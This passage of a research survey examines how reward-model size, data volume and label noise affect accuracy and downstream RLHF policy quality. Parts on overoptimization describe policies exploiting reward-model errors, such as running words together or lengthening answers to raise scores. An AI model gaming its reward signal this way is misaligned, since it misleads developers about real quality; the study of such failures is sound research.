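| Chatbot Arena, Llama models | *Skywork-Reward-V2* | 1B–8B | 26 million | 3.6 | – |

### Why the gains differ

The experiments disagree partly because they cover different ranges of model size. Accuracy rose by 1.4 points or more per doubling in experiments that stayed below about 13B parameters, and by 0.6 or less in those that extended well beyond that size. Gains also slowed as the Pythia models grew, which fits this explanation. But the HH-RLHF trend was shallow across the small sizes too, and the Llama models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* gained more per doubling above 3B than below it.

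Label noise only partly explains why doubling the parameters raised accuracy less on HH-RLHF than on summaries. Researchers agreed with the HH-RLHF crowdworkers about 63% of the time, compared with about 72% for the summary labelers. Under the equal-difficulty formula, labels that noisy would reduce the 1.8-point gain measured on summaries to about 1.4 points, but the actual gain on HH-RLHF was 0.5 points. Noise in the validation labels also shrinks the gains from parameters and data by the same factor, so it cannot change which is larger. Yet a doubling of parameters was worth 1.6 doublings of data for summaries, 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.2 for WebGPT.

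Noise in the training labels could change that ratio, since it affects what each model learns. Shen and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected responses in 30% of the training pairs. On HH-RLHF, the 350-million-parameter model kept 88.6% of its accuracy and a 7B model kept only 78.9%, so in this case the noise removed part of the advantage of size. The effect is not general, however, because a chat-tuned version of the same 7B model kept 92.7%. The team describes reward models as unaffected until 30 to 40% of labels are wrong, which is too generous, since even a model that keeps 95% of an accuracy of 70% loses 3.5 points, about as much as three doublings of the summary data had added.

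Some experiments avoid human noise by taking labels from a gold reward model, a large reward model that stands in for human judges. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled this way. They measured the quality of the answers these models selected rather than validation accuracy. The best quality they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, a curve that flattens slightly more than a log-linear trend. The two curves fit almost equally well, explaining 99.2% and 99.0% of the variation for the smallest model. Both still fit closely when they added random noise that changed a third of the labels.

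If accuracy followed the same flattening curve, the flattening would have been too slight for OpenAI to notice. Between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons, the last doubling would have added 93% as much accuracy as the first, a difference of less than 0.1 points.

Another possible cause is the size of the model that wrote the responses. If a reward model has to be about as large as that model to judge its text well, accuracy should jump near that size. This could explain both the sharp change on the summary comparisons, many of which came from models with a few billion parameters, and the shallow trend on HH-RLHF, where models with 52B parameters wrote most of the answers. The Chatbot Arena results are evidence against this explanation, because the answers there come from many chatbots, some far larger than 8B, and the Skywork models still improved steadily from 0.6B upward.

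HH-RLHF contains many pairs of similar responses because models from the same family wrote both. When Shen and colleagues trained only on pairs with clearly different responses, the 350-million-parameter model often improved, but models with 1 billion or more parameters did about as well when trained on a random sample of the same size.

On HH-RLHF, accuracy followed a straight line less closely when reward models learned from both the helpfulness and harmfulness comparisons than when they learned from only one kind. Labelers chose the better answer in the helpfulness comparisons and the worse one in the harmfulness comparisons, often for similar requests, so a model trained on both has to learn which standard applies.

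Parameter count is also a crude predictor of a reward model's accuracy. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the 8B Llama model was 6.7 points more accurate than the 8B Qwen3 model trained on the same pairs, a larger gap than the 5.3 points between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models. The training method can matter even more. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained 4B models to judge short stories, using labels from a gold reward model. Imitating a larger model's written reasoning gave 64.7% accuracy, and reinforcement learning on whether the verdict was correct gave 83.2%. A developer who changes the base model or training method along with the size can therefore see a gain several times larger than 1.8 points per doubling, or no gain.

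## What the extra accuracy was worth in later RLHF work

### How later developers chose a reward model

In the main runs of the summarization study, the reward model was as large as the policy. OpenAI dropped this practice for InstructGPT, a family of models trained to follow users' instructions. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI used only 6B reward models, even for its 175B policy, which saved a lot of computation. Training a 175B reward model could also be unstable, which made it less suitable as a starting point for the value function, the part of PPO that predicts the final reward from an incomplete response.

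The InstructGPT paper cites the summarization study for its loss, its reinforcement learning method and its close contact with labelers, but does not cite the size trend when explaining the choice of a 6B reward model. A 175B reward model is 4.9 doublings larger, so by the 2020 trend it would have been almost 9 percentage points more accurate. By the shallower trends for WebGPT and HH-RLHF, the difference would have been about 2 points. Labelers still preferred the outputs of the 175B InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons.

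The team also changed how it collected comparisons, having labelers rank between 4 and 9 responses to each prompt. A ranking of 9 responses contains 36 comparisons, but many of these follow from the others, so they carry less information than 36 separate judgements. When the team shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfit within a single pass. Keeping all the comparisons for a prompt together in one training step stopped the overfitting and made the model much more accurate on validation data. The 2020 data trend came from separately labeled pairs, so it can't be applied directly to a count of comparisons from rankings.

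*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta trained reward models of several sizes for its chat models, retraining them as new comparisons arrived each week. Larger models were generally more accurate when trained on a similar amount of data. Accuracy was still rising when all the data had been used, which Meta took as a sign that more labels would help. The paper's discussion of these trends does not cite those from the 2020 study.

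Meta called reward model accuracy one of the most important proxies for the quality of the final chat model. It wrote that, all else being equal, a better reward model translates directly into a better chat model. The evidence for that link is mixed.

### Overoptimization in the 2020 study

To test for overoptimization, Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against one reward model with KL penalties of varying strength, then asked labelers to compare the resulting summaries with the human references. Policies that stayed fairly close to the supervised summarizer improved. As the policies moved further away, labelers liked their summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the model's scores became anti-correlated with human preferences. One of the overoptimized policies had a KL divergence of 250, compared with 18 and 14 for the study's final 1.3B and 6.7B policies.

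A summary can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and training makes both kinds more common. Once the policy has made the easy improvements, further increases in the score come increasingly from the reward model's mistakes.

The reward model in this test had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 47,000 comparisons. Training it on all 64,700 would have raised its accuracy by about half a percentage point if the 2020 study's trend for data size held. Enough optimization against a reward model almost as accurate as the final 1.3-billion-parameter one could still make its scores useless.

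A reward model's accuracy also changes as the policy trains. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates this with a toy problem in which each response is a point on a plane. The reward model ranked pairs from the starting policy accurately, but its accuracy fell quickly as the policy moved, and the true reward rose and then fell. Retraining the reward model with more weight on responses typical of the current policy made it accurate again on those responses. After three rounds of retraining, the policy was close to the optimum, while ordinary PPO stalled.

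The summarization study's own results are less clear on this point. Its 6.7B reward model was less accurate on pairs from the trained policy. Much of the drop may be because those pairs were harder to compare, since labelers also agreed with each other less on them.

Large differences in accuracy did affect the summaries. The OpenAI team sampled up to 2,048 summaries of each post and kept the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. It compared three reward models with ROUGE, an older metric based on word overlap with a reference summary, as the source of the scores. ROUGE agreed with labelers only about 57% of the time on summaries from the supervised models. The quality of the summaries selected with ROUGE peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, than with any of the reward models. But the accuracy gap in that comparison was around 10 percentage points, while doubling the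 data added about 1.

### Policies trained with larger reward models

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, an open reproduction, also trained policies at each model size and used GPT-3.5 to compare their summaries with the human references. Larger models did better, and the best 6.9B policy won nearly 80% of these comparisons. Some of this may be due to length, because the policies won more often when they wrote longer summaries.

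Two of the 1B policies won less than 20% of the time, and their KL divergences had reached about 50 and 85. With β set to 0.05, the KL penalty subtracted about 2.5 and 4.3 from their rewards, but their scores rose by more than that. The policies had learned to run words together, producing strings such as "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". Validation accuracy doesn't explain why these two runs failed so badly, since it differed by only about 0.2 points between random seeds of the 1B reward model.

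The reproduction scaled up the reward model and the policy together, so its results can't separate the effect of a better reward model from that of a better policy. The same is true of the 2020 study, in which labelers preferred the 1.3B policy's summaries to the reference summaries 61% of the time and the 6.7B policy's 70% of the time.

For *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA trained the same 7B policy against reward models from 7B to 72B, using the same recipe each time. The paper reports that the 72B reward model gave the best style-corrected results on ArenaHard, a benchmark of chat answers. It also raised accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition by around 3% over the 7B reward model, while coding results differed by less than 1%. The policy tended to raise its score by writing longer answers when trained with the 7B reward model, but answer lengths were much more stable with the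 72B one.

This is good evidence that a larger reward model can produce a better policy, but weaker evidence that accuracy is the reason. A higher RewardBench score did not always lead to a better ArenaHard result, and the NVIDIA team found that a reward model's vulnerability to exploitation mattered more.

### Less accurate reward models that worked as well

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024), Lee, Phatale and colleagues compared reward models with very different accuracies on the same Reddit summaries. They replaced the human labels with labels from PaLM 2, a Google language model, and kept the reward model and policy at the smallest PaLM 2 size (XS). They measured accuracy against held-out human labels and had people judge the final summaries. The last column of the table gives the estimated result for summaries of equal length.

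| Labels used to train the reward model | Reward model accuracy | Policy preferred to supervised summarizer | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 79.3% | 73% | 61% |
| Large PaLM 2, short instructions | 77.9% | 63% | 59% |
| Large PaLM 2, detailed instructions | 74.2% | 71% and 67% | 59% and 63% |
| PaLM 2 XS, detailed instructions | 66.4% | 68% | 59% |

The third row has two results because the team reports two evaluations of that setup, and the 4-point difference between them roughly indicates how noisy the evaluations are. Accuracy varies by almost 13 points across the table, but the length-adjusted preference varies by only 4 points.

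In a direct comparison, people were evenly split between the policy trained on human labels and the one trained on detailed AI labels, even though their reward models differed in accuracy by 5.1 percentage points. At the rate accuracy rose with data in the 2020 study, closing that gap would take about 25 times as many comparisons.

Of the two reward models trained on labels from the large PaLM 2, the one that learned from short instructions was 3.7 points more accurate, but people preferred summaries from the policy trained with the other 59% of the time, or 55% after adjusting for length. This compares only one pair of policies, and Lee and colleagues are cautious about generalizing from it.

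Results on conversations were similar. For helpfulness, the reward model trained on AI labels was 8.2 points less accurate than the one trained on human labels, but the policies trained with them tied. For harmlessness, it was 2.4 points less accurate, yet people rated 88% of its policy's responses harmless, compared with 76% for the policy trained with human labels.

Part of the accuracy gap comes from the test itself. A reward model trained on human labels learns the labelers' particular habits, which raises its accuracy on the held-out labels. The way the team chose its final policies may also have hidden real differences. It saved several versions of each policy during training, had a language model judge them against the supervised summarizer, and inspected a dozen examples by hand. This would tend to remove overoptimized versions, where a weak reward model does the most damage.

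In another experiment, PaLM 2 XS replaced the reward model, rating each new summary from 1 to 10 during training. People preferred the resulting policy to the one in the last row of the table 60% of the time. The team suggests that a reward model becomes less accurate as the policy's summaries diverge from the data the reward model was trained on, and that some of the quality of another model's judgements is lost when a reward model is trained on them.

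### Experiments with a gold reward model

Human evaluation is too expensive for testing many model sizes and datasets, so in 2022 Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They found that the gold model's score first rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, then declined. When they varied the size of the reward model used for optimization and the number of comparisons it was trained on, the effect of size followed a simple pattern, but they described the effect of data as less clean.

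Aouad and colleagues returned to the data question in 2026. They derive a limit on how much a policy can improve when it learns from M comparisons and its KL divergence can't exceed K:

gain ≤ σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality among responses, p is the share of all responses relevant to a given prompt, and the logarithm is natural. Ignoring constants, the gain grows with the square root of min(log M, K).

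The formula comes from modeling each response's quality as a random draw from a bell curve. The chance that a draw lies more than t standard deviations above the mean falls roughly as e^(−t²/2). The best of n draws therefore lies near the point where n × e^(−t²/2) equals 1, which gives t = √(2 log n). Each extra draw helps less than the one before. On average, the best of 10 draws is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2.

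Both the comparisons and the KL budget limit the number of draws the policy can choose from:

- M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the data contain no information about the quality of any others. About 2pM of those responses are relevant to a given prompt.
- Always choosing the best of n equally likely responses produces a KL divergence of log n, so a budget of K allows a choice among about e^K responses.

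The smaller number determines the gain. Aouad and colleagues also construct a procedure that reaches the same square-root form up to a constant, even with noisy labels.

For the experiment, a 70B gold reward model labeled 300 pairs of responses to each of up to 1,000 prompts. The team trained reward models of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters on these labels and had each choose the best of N responses to 128 new prompts, with N as high as 8,192. For each model size, the highest average gold score across all values of N followed the square-root formula closely, and a plain logarithm fit almost as well.

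If data is the limit, doubling the number of comparisons from 32,000 to 64,000 raises its natural logarithm from 10.37 to 11.07. The square root of the ratio of the logarithms is 1.033, so the gain over the starting policy grows by about 3%. A gain 10% larger than at 32,000 would take about 280,000 comparisons, and a gain twice as large would take about 10^18. If the KL budget is the limit, more comparisons don't increase the gain.

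The KL budget should grow with the data, but only by about 0.7 for each doubling of the comparisons. The formula doesn't give the budget's absolute size, because p is unknown in practice. It also can't be applied directly to PPO, because in the 2020 study PPO policies were further from the supervised summarizer than best-of-N policies with the same average score.

The experiment has other limits. No humans judged the responses, and the team selected among existing responses instead of training a policy. Every increase in data also added new prompts, so the result doesn't show what more comparisons on the same prompts would be worth.

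### Why accuracy predicts policy quality only loosely

How well accuracy predicts the result depends on how a developer uses the reward model. *RewardBench 2* (2025) finds that accuracy on its benchmark is a good guide for best-of-N sampling, but that for training with PPO, high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient. One likely reason is that best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, which is all that accuracy measures, while in PPO their size matters too. Another is that the responses in best-of-N come from a fixed model, while in PPO the reward model has to judge text from a policy that keeps changing.

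*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* argues mathematically that the spread of a reward model's scores matters as well as its accuracy. Reinforcement learning makes a response more or less likely depending on how its score compares with the average. If the policy's responses all get nearly the same score, training barely changes the policy, even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly. A less accurate reward model with a wider spread of scores can therefore produce a better policy in the same amount of training. The spread also depends on which responses the policy writes, so the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another.

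The KL penalty adds to this effect. Suppose half of a policy's summaries of each post are good before RL training, and the penalty's weight, β, is 0.05, as in the 2020 study. The best policy under the penalty multiplies the odds of a good summary by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in score between good and bad summaries. With a perfectly accurate reward model and a gap of 0.01, the share of good summaries rises only from 50% to 55%. With a reward model that has a gap of 0.5 but gets the order backwards on one post in ten, the policy writes good summaries for almost all of the other posts, or about 90% overall.

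A developer could fix this example by multiplying all the scores by 50 or lowering β. Neither would help as much if the scores were well spread on some posts and bunched together on others, because one multiplier can't suit both.

Mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. If a reward model misranks two responses that the policy almost never writes, the mistake hardly affects training but lowers accuracy as much as any other. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that some ranking errors are harmless or even helpful to this kind of training. The paper proposes versions of accuracy that weight errors by the harm they do. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these usually predicted the quality of the trained policy better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

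*RewardBench 2* suggests that developers use the training recipe of the highest-scoring published reward model to build a new one within their own setup. It recommends against simply taking the published model.
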